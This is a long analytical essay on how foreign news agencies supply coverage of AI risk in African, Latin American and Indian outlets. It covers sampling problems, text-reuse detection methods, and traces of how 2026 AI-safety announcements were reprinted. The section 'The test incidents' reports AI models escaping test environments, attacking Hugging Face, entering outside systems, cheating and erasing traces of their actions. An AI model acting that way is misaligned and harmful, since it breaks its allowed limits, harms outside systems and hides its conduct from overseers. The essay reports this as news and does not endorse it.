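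That doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the access view, in which newspapers import AI news because AI is developed elsewhere. African newspapers also import news about nearby countries. The editors in the survey said that agencies were cheaper than maintaining a full newsroom and foreign correspondents, and 63% of the outlets had no correspondents elsewhere on the continent. The comparison is loose because the outlets and years differ, but cost seems to explain the reliance on agencies at least as much as the location of AI laboratories does.

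### How the sample changes the answer

South Africa and Nigeria publish far more online news in English than the other 24 countries, and they supplied 73% of the articles with AI in the headline. To keep the two from dominating the sample, Nkoala and colleagues planned to take 100 random articles from each of the six countries with the most articles and every article from the other 20.

| Country | Articles with AI in the headline | Share of all 7,699 | Articles sampled | Share of the 948 |
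|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2,849 | 37% | 100 | 11% |
| Nigeria | 2,749 | 36% | 100 | 11% |
| Ghana | 893 | 12% | 89 | 9% |
| Kenya | 598 | 8% | 80 | 8% |
| Uganda | 146 | 2% | 146 | 15% |
| Libya | 116 | 2% | 85 | 9% |
| Other 20 countries | 348 | 5% | 348 | 37% |

Ghana, Kenya and Libya fell short of 100 articles each, by 46 in total, and Uganda exceeded 100 by the same number. The researchers may have made up the shortfall with extra articles from Uganda, though they don't mention doing so. The extra articles give Uganda more weight in the sample than Nigeria, although Uganda accounts for 2% of all the articles and Nigeria for 36%.

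This matters if small and large countries use agencies differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that agencies write 10% of AI articles in South Africa and Nigeria, where newspapers are bigger and have more specialist reporters, and 30% everywhere else. South Africa and Nigeria make up 21% of the sample, so the sample gives an agency share of 0.21 × 10% + 0.79 × 30%, or about 26%. In the full set they make up 73%, and the agency share is 0.73 × 10% + 0.27 × 30%, or about 15%. The sampling plan alone would have raised the estimate by more than half. If large newspapers instead buy more agency copy than small ones, which is also possible, the sample would underestimate the agency share.

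The plan was reasonable for the researchers' main purpose of examining the language of AI coverage across the continent. But it is a poor basis for estimating how much African AI news comes from AFP, unless someone weights each country's articles back to their true share. That would be easy with a breakdown of suppliers by country, but the paper gives only the combined percentages. Neither weighted nor unweighted percentages would account for readership, so an article in a Lagos daily with a large audience would count the same as one on a site that hardly anybody visits.

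### Detecting copied text

All these figures are minimums because they rely on credits and miss agency copy published without attribution. For a more accurate estimate, researchers have to compare the text of published articles with the agencies' copy.

Text reuse detection finds copied passages by comparing word sequences across articles. A program records every run of five consecutive words in each article, so a 600-word report has 596 overlapping runs. Two reporters who write separately about the same event will rarely produce many of the same runs, apart from names, titles and quotations.

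Suppose a newspaper in Kampala receives a 600-word agency report and prints the first 150 words under its own name. If no run of five consecutive words occurs twice, the printed version has 146 such runs and the original has 596, including all 146. Researchers can measure the overlap in two ways. Containment is the share of the printed version's runs that also occur in the original, here 146 out of 146, or 1.0. Jaccard similarity is the number of runs the two texts share divided by the number that occur in either, here 146 out of 596, or 0.24.

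Every word came from the agency, so a score of 1.0 is the better description. Jaccard similarity is low because it counts the 450 words the editor cut as a difference between the texts. It works well for finding near-identical articles but badly for finding short extracts, and agencies write their reports so that editors can cut them from the bottom.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) applied Jaccard similarity, with a cut-off of 0.6, to 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. That cut-off would miss a copy that kept fewer than about 360 words of a 600-word report. The researchers reduced the problem by comparing only the first 2,000 characters of each article, or roughly 330 words, but the 150-word brief from Kampala would still score about 0.45, below the cut-off.

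Light editing matters much less. Each changed word breaks at most five runs, so changing ten scattered words in the 600-word report still leaves 546 of the 596 runs intact, and the Jaccard similarity is about 0.85. Metales and colleagues tested this by editing 200 articles the way a client newspaper might. They removed the dateline, the agency's credit and the first line, and cut the last 30%. The program still matched 92% of the edited versions to their originals.

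Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would mean about 20 billion comparisons, so the researchers used a shortcut called MinHash. The computer assigns a random-looking number to every five-word run and keeps only the smallest number for each article. Across two articles, every distinct run is equally likely to have the smallest number, and that number is kept for both articles only if they share that run. The chance that their smallest numbers match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. The computer repeats this with 64 different ways of assigning numbers and counts the matches, which gives a fair estimate of the similarity from 64 numbers per article instead of the full text.

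The program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy in another outlet. This is a minimum, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many of the matching copies were in the rest. It covers all copying, not just agency copy. An AI assistant drafted labels for 150 of the linked pairs, and two of the researchers checked some of them. Agency copy accounted for 52 pairs, sharing between newspapers with the same owner for 40, and syndicated material for 22. Another 27 pairs were linked by mistake because they shared login notices or similar standard text.

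A match shows that two articles share text but not where the text came from. Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, developed a way to distinguish agency copy from press releases, copying between newspapers and cases where two outlets had used the same source. The last distinction is especially important for AI warnings. The one-sentence statement on extinction that AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023 has 22 words. If two reporters independently quote it in full, their articles will share 18 five-word runs, which alone gives a 100-word brief a containment of almost 0.2.

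The surest way to identify agency copy is to compare newspaper articles with the reports the agency sent. Boumans, Trilling and colleagues did this for a year of Dutch news in *The agency makes the (online) news world go round*, using 119,452 agency reports and 247,161 news articles. They attributed up to 75% of online articles to the agency and found that many were word-for-word copies. Nicholls found less agency copy than earlier studies had, so the Dutch figure may not hold elsewhere. But if Dutch newspapers rely this heavily on an agency despite having far more money than most African ones, AFP probably wrote more than the 15% of African AI articles that carried its name.

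### Translated and rewritten copy

A Spanish translation of an English report shares almost no five-word runs with the original. "Humans losing control over AI systems" and "que los humanos pierdan el control sobre los sistemas de IA" mean the same thing but share only the word "control". Comparing word sequences would therefore misclassify a Peruvian newspaper's line-by-line translation of a Reuters report as the newspaper's own story.

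Sometimes a researcher can compare a newspaper in Lima with the Spanish text that AFP, EFE or Europa Press sent out, and the ordinary method works again. Copied mistakes can also help identify the source. If the repeated "graves" in the Europa Press report about Dario Amodei appeared on a site in Quito, a researcher could trace the story to the agency without using a computer to compare the texts.

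Reports in Hindi and Swahili are harder to match to agency copy, because the newspaper or a national agency often translates the text itself. Researchers could machine-translate everything into English and compare word sequences, but a report translated from English into Hindi and back rarely keeps the same wording. They could instead compare meanings, using a multilingual language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings whatever their language, so a Hindi sentence that closely follows an English one should have a similar embedding.

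Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, used this method on the Slovenian Press Agency. The agency gave them its own English-language articles, of which they used 1,037, and the 237,551 reports it had received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. For each sentence in the Slovenian agency's articles, the program looked for foreign sentences with a similar meaning from the same day. It discarded any that had arrived after the article was written and kept the earliest remaining one as the likely source.

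The program first found 8,432 matching pairs of sentences, but the timing check ruled out more than half of them because the supposed copy was older than the original. After the check, 387 of the 1,037 articles (37%) still had a match. The researchers' headline figure is 52%, which presumably includes articles whose matches the check had ruled out.

The Slovenian journalists had mostly rewritten the material they borrowed. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one other sentence, and the rest combined, split or summarised several. The borrowed material tended to be in the middle or at the end of an article, and the opening was more often original, so a researcher who compares only the first few paragraphs will miss many imported stories. Metales and colleagues found a smaller effect in English, where checking the last 2,000 characters as well as the first 2,000 raised the share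 of linked articles from 18.9% to 20%.

Comparing meanings, however, can mistake similar passages for copied ones. When Kuntur and colleagues tested their method on pairs of English passages, genuine paraphrases and passages that merely resembled each other both scored above 0.7 on average, well over the cut-off of 0.6. This would be a constant problem with AI warnings. If an Indian reporter and an AFP reporter summarise the same blog post, many of their sentences will mean the same thing, although neither copied the other. A person would have to look for better evidence of copying, such as the same quotations in the same order, or a quotation from an outside expert who spoke only to AFP.

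AI rewriting now creates the same difficulty within a single language. Metales and colleagues had three language models reword 200 articles each while keeping every fact, name and number. Their program, which had caught 92% of the edited reprints, caught none of the reworded ones. They had more success with a test that counts the people, places and organisations in an article that don't appear in an earlier one, because an independent reporter usually adds new names. The test separated the machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of real articles that had drawn on a common source. A newsroom in Accra can now use AI to reword an agency report in seconds, so counts for 2026 will be less reliable than counts for 2023 unless researchers know which newsrooms do this.

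### Newspapers that are African in name

On 8 June 2026 the website Africa Leader published *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high*, a report on a blog post in which Anthropic proposed a way for AI companies to slow down or pause together. The report has a San Francisco dateline, a named author and no agency credit. It quotes Anthropic, OpenAI and a researcher at the University of Toronto, but nobody from Africa. Someone counting bylines would probably record it as an African outlet's own article.

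The time stamp on the page, though, is GMT+10, which is Sydney time. Despite its name, Africa Leader is a foreign publication. Midwest Radio Network, an Australian company that also owns radio stations west of Sydney, operates it for Big News Network, which is based in Dubai, according to South Africa Today.

The same company operates more than 100 such sites, including the Kenya Star, the Nigeria Sun, the Zimbabwe Star, the India Gazette, the Kolkata Sun, the Brazil Sun and the Argentina Star. Midwest Radio Network says it picked the places that people most often searched for news about and gave each a title that sounded like a newspaper. If several of these sites carry the same report, a careless researcher could count one text as local journalism from three continents.

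The Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab made a more serious allegation about the network in 2020. Global Voices' *European NGO uncovers a 15 year Indian disinformation campaign* (2020) reported that the group linked Big News Network and another company to more than 500 "fake local media" in 95 countries, which it accused of spreading negative stories about Pakistan and China. The allegation concerns South Asian politics, and the Anthropic story reads like an ordinary news summary. The problem for a count of AI coverage is only where the site is run.

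Nkoala and colleagues don't publish a list of their outlets, so readers can't tell whether sites like these were in the sample. The Burkinabe "newspaper" with the name of an advertising guide suggests that CivicSignal's country labels need checking. Text reuse detection wouldn't solve this by itself. It could show that the Kenya Star and the Nigeria Sun had printed the same words, but the match would look like one African newspaper copying another. Researchers have to find out who runs each site before they start counting.

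### Argentina, Brazil and India

The nearest Latin American equivalent is Sandoval's (2024) study of five Argentine news sites: La Nación, Infobae, MDZ Online, Clarín and Página/12. Sandoval collected 1,263 articles on AI, robots and automation and coded a sample of 295 by hand. Fewer than half were the sites' own work. A quarter came from agencies or other publications, including newspapers in North America, Europe and elsewhere in Latin America. Sandoval could not determine who wrote the remaining third.

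Because the source of that third is unknown, outside suppliers' share of the coverage could be anywhere from 25%, if the sites wrote all the unidentified articles themselves, to about 58%, if they wrote none of them. Sandoval saw signs that many of these articles were lightly adapted press material from technology companies. For example, Infobae and Clarín both ran stories about a new Spotify feature with an artificial voice. Some of the agencies and partner newspapers may also have been Argentine, so some of the outside material may not have been foreign.

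Sandoval also recorded where each event took place, which Nkoala and colleagues did not. Fewer than a fifth of the articles were about events in Argentina or the surrounding region, and half of all articles with an identifiable location were about events in the United States. The sites themselves wrote more than four-fifths of the stories about local events, many of which covered Argentine technology such as crop-spraying systems. By rough arithmetic on these rounded shares, they wrote only about a third of the stories about events abroad.

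This is the best available clue to where coverage of catastrophic AI risk comes from, because nearly all warnings, open letters and laboratory accidents are foreign events. If the Argentine pattern holds for them, roughly two-thirds of such stories are imported or of unknown origin, and the rest may include articles that local journalists assembled from foreign reports. It is only a clue because Sandoval stopped collecting on 1 March 2023, three weeks before the first big open letter, and some of the articles date from as early as 2001.

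In *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026) analysed 104 articles published in January 2024 by the Brazilian newspapers Folha de S.Paulo and O Globo. They recorded which section each article appeared in, which topics it linked with AI and how favourable it was. They didn't set out to count agency articles, and these two newspapers are among the country's richest, so they would be a poor guide to small ones.

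There seems to be no published count of Indian AI coverage by supplier. Indian newspapers most often credit Indian agencies, which would complicate such a count in a way that hardly arises in Argentina. Asian News International (ANI), one of the largest of these agencies, supplies hundreds of outlets, including The Print and Business Standard. Yet Thomson Reuters owns a large minority stake in ANI, as OCCRP's *India's Largest News Agency, Part-Owned by Reuters, Continues to Quote Fake Sources* (2023) reported. Reuters subscribers can also use ANI's pictures and video.

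It makes more sense to classify an ANI story about OpenAI by who did the reporting than by who owns the agency, because a minority shareholder in Toronto doesn't choose ANI's headlines. The story is Indian if an ANI journalist in Delhi telephoned Indian researchers about an open letter, but if the journalist condensed a Reuters report, it is foreign copy that has passed through an Indian agency. Both stories would carry the same credit, so again somebody has to compare the texts.

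### A count that would settle the question

To answer this properly, a researcher would first list outlets in each region and check who runs them. The list would include newspapers in Hindi, Swahili and other local languages as well as those in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The researcher would then collect everything those outlets published in the weeks after particular events, such as the open letters of 2023 and the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. People who read each language would then pick out the stories about catastrophic risk by reading the full text, not just the headlines.

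A random sample of about 385 stories per region would be enough to estimate the foreign share to within five percentage points. Comparing countries within a region would require several hundred stories from each country. The researcher would weight each country by how much it publishes, to avoid the distortion in the African count, and ideally give a second figure weighted by how many people read each outlet.

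The researcher would also need everything that Reuters, AFP, AP, EFE, Xinhua and the main national agencies sent out in those weeks, in every language and every updated version. With these, the researcher could calculate containment for each story and report how much of the printed text came from a foreign agency, with or without a credit. For translated and reworded stories, the researcher would need to compare meanings and then have a person check the results. Syndicated columns and press releases would have their own categories, since a newspaper that prints a column from New York has made a different choice from one that prints an agency report.

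If foreign text made up most of the words in, say, 70% of the stories, that would show that most of the coverage is imported. Imported warnings would be a smaller issue if the share of such stories were only 30%. The computing would cost little, and the main expense would be the archives, which agencies sell. However, the Slovenian agency gave researchers its complete incoming feed, and PTI or the News Agency of Nigeria could do the same.

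## How the warnings of 2023 and 2026 were reprinted

A full count of reprints would require the agencies' archives, but anyone can follow a single story from site to site. News pages usually show when a story was posted and often name who supplied it, and some still contain marks that an editor meant to delete.

### The warnings of 2023

Three events made AI extinction international news in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, had left Google and could now speak freely about its dangers. On 30 May scientists and executives released the 22-word statement on extinction.

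The May statement was the easiest to reprint because an agency could quote all of it in the first paragraph or two, where editors were unlikely to cut it. The pause letter ran to several paragraphs and had many signatories, so reporters had to choose what to quote and whom to name, and many named Elon Musk. The agencies reported Hinton's departure second-hand, by summarising another newspaper's interview. The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter to the suggestion that he had left Google in order to criticise it, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. A newspaper that had already printed an early agency version would have had to revise it.

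The Ghanaian site Yen ran an AFP story about critics who called the pause letter a "hot mess" of hype. Critics argued that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from harm it was already causing. AFP thus supplied both the warning and an attack on it, as the access view predicts. But a client can run either story without the other, so Yen's headline doesn't show what a typical Ghanaian reader saw.

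Reprints from 2023 are already hard to trace, because many of the links have died. The stories of 2026 are much easier to follow.

### The "pause" of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a blog post about AI systems that might soon help to build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted the company as wanting the world to have the "option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development. A day later the Nigerian broadcaster Channels Television ran a much firmer headline on its website, *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). The article's first sentence said Anthropic had "suggested" a pause, which is weaker than the headline but still stronger than wanting the option of one.

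The text of the Channels Television story is clearly AFP's, not an embellishment by an editor in Lagos. The byline is "Channels Television", and apart from a photo credit, "AFP" appears only at the foot, after about 610 words. But Inquirer's *Anthropic calls for pause in global AI development*, from the Philippines, has the same opening under an AFP byline. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* also has that opening, and attributes one of the company's quotations to AFP. Later paragraphs in Philstar's *Anthropic calls pause global AI development* (2026) match the Nigerian ones word for word.

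The headline is very probably AFP's as well. The Irish trade site TechCentral.ie used it on the same day, in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). "Pause of" is slightly odd English, and editors in Lagos and Dublin are unlikely to have chosen it independently. The Inquirer's editor seems to have changed it to "pause in".

So the Nigerian station passed on an exaggeration from a foreign agency, which fits the dependence view. The exaggeration was mild, because the same Anthropic post described a worldwide slowdown as likely to be "a good thing", and AFP's second and third paragraphs stated the position accurately. Readers who saw only the headline on their phones would have missed those paragraphs.

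A second Nigerian site, News Times, ran the same AFP report under a softer headline, *Anthropic suggests pause of global AI development* (2026). Its version lacks a paragraph in which AFP suggested that Elon Musk might dislike a pause just as SpaceX's stock-market debut was expected to bring him a trillion-dollar fortune. The paragraph may have been missing from the text News Times received, rather than cut by its editor. In the Channels Television version, it comes between two statements from the company, and the second statement ends with "Anthropic said", as it does in Philstar. News Times has "it said" there, which would fit a text where the second statement directly followed the first.

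Most likely, AFP first sent a version without the paragraph about Musk. When its desk added that paragraph, it had to change "it" to "Anthropic", because "it" would have seemed to refer to one of Musk's companies. An editor in Nigeria could have cut the paragraph and then changed "Anthropic" back to "it", but few people cutting agency copy in a hurry would bother. Without the second version, a researcher would probably have attributed the missing paragraph to local editing.

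Other African outlets wrote their own versions. In Nigeria, Nairametrics' *Anthropic calls for coordinated mechanism to pause AI development* (2026) drew on the company's post. Its first sentence includes a condition that AFP's headline left out, that a pause would come only if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. In Morocco, the web address of Le Matin's *Anthropic veut créer une pédale de frein mondiale* (2026) still contains the words "propose une pause mondiale" ("proposes a global pause"), but the published headline refers to a global brake pedal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Le Matin apparently preferred that image, which summarizes an "option to slow" better than "pause" does.

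In Kenya, Eastleigh Voice's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development* kept the stronger wording in its headline but added that the United States, Europe and Asia had begun to introduce frameworks for AI safety, while Kenya had not. The Fintech Africa's *Anthropic Calls for a Global AI Slowdown* (2026) went further and promised to explain what the call meant for "Africa's Digital Future". Africa Leader, which an Australian company runs, had the most cautious headline, about a slowdown "if risks become too high".

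These rewritten stories support the local-control view, because editors in Nigeria, Morocco and Kenya wrote different stories from the same announcement. They also weaken one argument for access, that outlets without agency copy will fall back on promotional material. Nairametrics worked from a company's own blog post and wrote a more accurate headline than AFP's.

### The first hours of 12 September

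Dario Amodei published the call for slower development early on Saturday 12 September. The first reports came out within minutes of each other. Times below are in UTC, which is five hours ahead of Bogotá and Kingston and five and a half hours behind Delhi.

By 15:24 the Belo Horizonte newspaper Estado de Minas had published AFP's story on its site as *CEO da Anthropic pede desaceleração no ritmo de desenvolvimento da IA* (2026). The text is two paragraphs long, about 80 words, and misspells "ritmo", the Portuguese for "pace", as "rirmo" in Amodei's main quotation. Below it are six sets of initials not meant for readers, "tu/sst/msp/mr/dg/yr", presumably those of the AFP reporter, editors and translators who worked on the story.

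Other details suggest that nobody in Belo Horizonte looked at the page before it went up. Its picture file is a blank placeholder, and the site lists "AFP" as a reporter, with an email address from the newspaper's wellness section. The misspelling therefore probably came from AFP, although only the feed itself could prove it.

The newspaper probably didn't cut the story to 80 words, because AFP's full report is unlikely to have existed at 15:24. Readers in Belo Horizonte got the news 43 minutes before The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), which has the complete text, went online in Singapore. That speed gives some support to the access view, but the initials support the dependence view more strongly because they suggest that no local editor exercised any judgement.

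Europa Press had its own, much longer story on Notimérica at 15:27. The Canadian site Digital Journal had AFP's English report up by 15:30, as *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). It updated the page at 16:08:11, 15 seconds after The Straits Times posted AFP's full report of about 410 words. Two sites so far apart would hardly act so close together unless both were taking the story straight from the feed, so AFP must have sent the full version at about that time.

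Jamaica Observer's *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) went up an hour later, at 17:11, with AFP's headline and an AFP photograph. Its opening contains nothing about Jamaica and differs from the one in The Straits Times only in house style. The Straits Times has "chief executive officer" and "Sept 12" where the Observer has "CEO" and "Saturday", and the Observer expands "US companies" to "United States (US) companies".

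By 19:04 AFP could report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both agreed with Amodei, and it changed its headline, as in CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Some clients replaced the old story with the new one. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) still has the first headline in its web address. The Jamaica Observer published the story two hours before the update and last changed the page three seconds after it went up, so its version still has Amodei calling for a slowdown without the support of either rival.

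The order of AFP's paragraphs affects what readers see when a client cuts the story from the bottom. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". AFP put that sentence second from last, after the June call, the petition and an explanation of how laboratories train models. A newspaper that kept only the first 200 words would have mentioned a slowdown, a resignation and "serious" risks, but not anybody dying. The 80-word Brazilian version doesn't mention Coxon.

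### Reuters, CNN and newspapers' own versions

La República, a Colombian business daily, published Reuters' Spanish report as *CEO de Anthropic insta a empresas de IA a ralentizar el desarrollo* (2026) at 17:07 UTC, or 12:07 in Bogotá. The photograph's file name includes the Bogotá time 12:05:30, about two minutes earlier. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) appears to be Reuters' English version, and its headline continues "amid fears over misuse". La República mentions those fears in the summary line below its headline, along with the researcher's resignation.

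All three agencies were reporting the same blog post, but the agency a newspaper subscribed to affected what its readers saw first. La República opened with people misusing AI, and the Jamaica Observer with the risks of "superintelligent" computers. AP's headline, which the Irish Examiner ran as *Anthropic boss says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), was about safety in general. Local editors could choose between these emphases only if their newspapers paid for more than one agency.

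CNN Chile published *El CEO de Anthropic aboga por "moderar el ritmo"* (2026), about 320 words long, the same day without naming an author or supplier. It reads like a translation of a report by the American network. It links to three documents in English, and its last sentence breaks off for "—escribió—" ("he wrote"), as an English news report would. The photograph, from EFE, belonged to another story. Its caption describes a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment towards 20%, and the number in the photograph's file name indicates that it was prepared on 10 September, two days before Amodei's post.

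Translators also changed what Amodei appeared to say. In English the post reads "Progress will still seem fast, and we must make wise use of the time". AFP's Portuguese version is faithful apart from a misspelling. CNN Chile turned "will still seem fast" into "will still be fast". Europa Press also replaced "must", writing that progress "would" still be fast and "we would" use the time wisely. Amodei's statement of what the industry must do therefore reached readers of Notimérica as a cheerful prediction. The original is online, but it is in English, and most people don't check a news agency's quotations.

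The Hindustan Times wrote its own headline, and perhaps its own story. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* (2026) appeared at 17:02 and has a photograph labelled "FILES-US-TECHNOLOGY-AI-ANTHROPIC". The Jamaica Observer's AFP photograph has the same label, with different punctuation. The article's wording also seems to draw partly on AFP. Its headline, summary and photograph description quote Amodei as saying "We must slow the pace", "building it too fast is reckless" and "more prudence", which all appear in the six sentences that AFP had picked from the post.

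Nearly everybody quoted the first phrase, so it isn't evidence of copying. The other two phrases are better evidence of copying, because Europa Press and CNN Chile quoted different passages from the same post, about bioterrorism and self-improving machines. The story's web address also contains a long number that appears to be a timestamp for 16:13. If it is, somebody in Delhi opened the draft less than six minutes after AFP sent its full report and worked on it for 49 minutes. That would be more attention than the story got in Belo Horizonte, but much of the reporting probably came from New York.

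### The next two days

By Sunday the support from Altman and Musk had become the main news. In IBTimes India, Gupta's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026) quoted Altman directly from a post on X. The Hindi press also carried the story. The headline of Jagran's *साइबर अटैक और सुरक्षा को लेकर चिंता* (2026) begins with worry about cyberattacks and security before mentioning Amodei, the brakes, and Musk and Altman's agreement. The article's summary mentions the dangers of "super-intelligent" systems and the need to give society a chance to adjust. Both ideas are in AFP's report, but the Jagran page doesn't make clear where its text came from.

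If Jagran did work from AFP, its version fits the prediction that editors change most where they have to translate. AFP's headlines didn't mention cyberattacks, but the Hindi editor started with them. The Hindustan Times also wrote a new headline, though it had nothing to translate, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the prediction.

One of Morocco's two very different versions, Le Matin's *Anthropic appelle à ralentir la vitesse de développement de l'IA* (2026), has the newspaper's own byline. Six hours earlier, Lecourrier.vn had published AFP's French report as *Le patron d'Anthropic appelle à ralentir la vitesse de développement de l'IA* (2026). The two headlines share nine words in a row, including the slightly clumsy "ralentir la vitesse" ("slow the speed"). This suggests that Le Matin used agency copy without attribution, but the headline alone doesn't show where the rest of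 the article came from. Le Matin also added that the call followed "worrying" incidents, a word that isn't in the AFP text Lecourrier.vn printed.

The other Moroccan version is certainly local, because no news agency would send out a sentence like its opening. *AI CEOs Are Literally Saying* (El Khyat, 2026) is a one-minute item in English, published in the French-language La Nouvelle Tribune. It opens by saying that the people building the AI future want everyone "to take a breath".

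On Sunday evening AFP followed its news report with an explainer, which Canada's Digital Journal ran as *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). About 14 hours later, India's Deccan Chronicle ran it as *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), with an AP photograph of Amodei. One sentence differs between the two. The Canadian version lists Amodei's supporters as "his counterpart at OpenAI, Sam Altman", followed directly by Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which can be misread as placing all three at OpenAI. The Indian version avoids this by adding "as well as from" before Musk's name. An editor in Hyderabad may have fixed it, or AFP may have done so in a later version.

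In Chile, El Mostrador published *Por qué el director de Anthropic, una de las grandes firmas, pide* (2026) on Monday in a section called "Sin Editar" ("unedited"). The photograph's filename is a long string of letters and digits, like those the BBC uses, and BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish service, often begins headlines with "Por qué" ("why"). The BBC is therefore the most likely supplier, but a photograph and text can come from different organisations, as the Deccan Chronicle's page shows.

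The table lists the September reports in order of publication. It leaves out follow-ups in which local reporters looked for reactions at home.

| Outlet | Supplier | Time (UTC) | Section | Headline, translated or shortened where needed | Length and changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estado de Minas, Brazil | AFP | 12 Sept, 15:24 | Internacional | Anthropic CEO asks for slowdown in pace of AI development | About 80 words; misspelling and desk initials left in |
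| Notimérica, for Latin America | Europa Press | 12 Sept, 15:27 | Política | Anthropic CEO asks to "slow the pace" of AI development and warns of "losing control" | About 340 words; the agency's own site |
| Hindustan Times, India | Own text, probably drawing on AFP | 12 Sept, 17:02 | World News | Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models: "We must slow the pace" | New headline; apparently an AFP photograph |
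| La República, Colombia | Reuters | 12 Sept, 17:07 | Globoeconomía | Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow development of new models | Misuse in the summary, not the headline; updated at 21:55 |
| Jamaica Observer | AFP | 12 Sept, 17:11 | International News | Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development | AFP's headline; house style only in the opening |
| CNN Chile | No credit; probably CNN | 12 Sept | Mundo | Anthropic CEO argues for "moderating the pace" of the AI race | About 320 words; reused EFE photograph |
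| Jagran, India | Unclear; some ideas match AFP's | 13 Sept | World | Worry over cyberattacks and security… AI needs a brake, Anthropic CEO says; Musk and Altman agree | In Hindi; new emphasis |
| Gupta, IBTimes India | Own staff | 13 Sept, 06:53 | Society | Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development | Altman quoted from X |
| Le Matin, Morocco | Own byline; headline close to AFP's | 13 Sept, 10:25 | Hi-Tech | Anthropic calls for slowing the speed of AI development after "worrying" incidents | Incidents added to the headline |
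| Deccan Chronicle, India | AFP | 14 Sept, 10:20 | Technology | Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence? | "AI" spelled out; AP photograph |
| El Khyat, La Nouvelle Tribune, Morocco | Own staff | 14 Sept, 13:40 | Stache | AI CEOs Are Literally Saying: "Slow Down" | One-minute read, in English |
| El Mostrador, Chile | Unclear; probably the BBC | 14 Sept | Sin Editar | Why the head of Anthropic, one of the big firms, is asking to slow AI development | An explainer, not a news report |

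Most of these outlets filed the story under foreign affairs, the world economy or technology, whether or not they had written it themselves, and none filed it under national news.

### The test incidents

The September reports also covered earlier safety incidents at AI companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems during tests. The companies announced most of this themselves, so they largely chose the day and the wording. Many newspaper readers learned of the incidents only as background to Amodei's call, and how much they learned depended heavily on which version of the report their newspaper printed.

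AFP's full English report has one sentence about the incidents, in the tenth of its 15 paragraphs. That sentence mentions OpenAI and Hugging Face, gives no date and leaves out Anthropic's own cases. Someone who read the report in The Straits Times would have seen the head of Anthropic give a warning after a rival's accident.

AFP's French report is very different. In the version Lecourrier.vn printed, the OpenAI incident is in the first sentence and the incidents take up half of the ten paragraphs. The French text names both companies, explains what an AI agent is, and reports that the agents had coordinated with one another, formed a hierarchy, cheated and erased the traces of their actions. It ends with Amodei's fear that a group of agents could take control of the whole internet within six to twelve months.

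An editor in Dakar with AFP's French service could have printed a story about machines that had already misbehaved, while an editor in Accra with the English service had a story about an executive's opinion. Neither editor chose this difference, and AFP may not have either, since its French and English desks work separately and update at different times. A later English version evidently added the misbehaviour, because the subheading in Gulf News is about "rogue agents" seizing the internet. But clients that had already published the first version, such as the Jamaica Observer, may never have updated it.

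The other suppliers were in between. Europa Press gave the incidents a paragraph and noted that similar ones had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. CNN Chile repeated Amodei's description of the agents as a fanatically devoted collective and linked to an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Estado de Minas did not mention the incidents. Deccan Chronicle did not cover them until Monday, when it ran AFP's explainer, which mentioned several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic under the heading "Why now?".

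Of the three views, dependence explains this pattern best, because the differences are large and arose in the agencies' offices before any local editor saw the text. But there is little sign of the uniform message that the agencies' critics often expect, since even a single agency sent its clients two quite different stories. The access view is also partly right, because hardly any newspaper in Latin America or Africa could have investigated a break-in at Hugging Face on its own. Only Le Matin's editors seem to have made the incidents more prominent, by putting them in the headline.

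### Why these reprints can't give a rate

Four of the 12 reports in the table credit Reuters or AFP, and one is on an agency's own site. Together they make up about 42% of the table, but the 12 are not a random sample, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the agencies' share of all such reports.

Searching for a report's headline overstates the share of newspapers that copied it, because rewritten stories are harder to find that way. Suppose that 300 newspapers ran AFP's report under AFP's headline and another 100 rewrote it. The search might find 90% of the copies, or 270, but only 20% of the rewritten stories, or 20. Copies would then make up 93% of the results, though only 75% of all the stories. Searching for a reporter's name or a local angle would instead overstate the share of rewritten stories.

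Newspapers that published nothing are missing, as are stories that appeared only in print. An editor in Kampala may have seen AFP's report on Saturday evening and run a story about fuel prices instead. Rejecting a report is the strongest kind of local decision, but it leaves no page to find. Both African outlets in the September table are Moroccan, and the only Indian-language newspaper is in Hindi, so the table has nothing from Lagos or Nairobi and nothing in Swahili, Bengali or Tamil.

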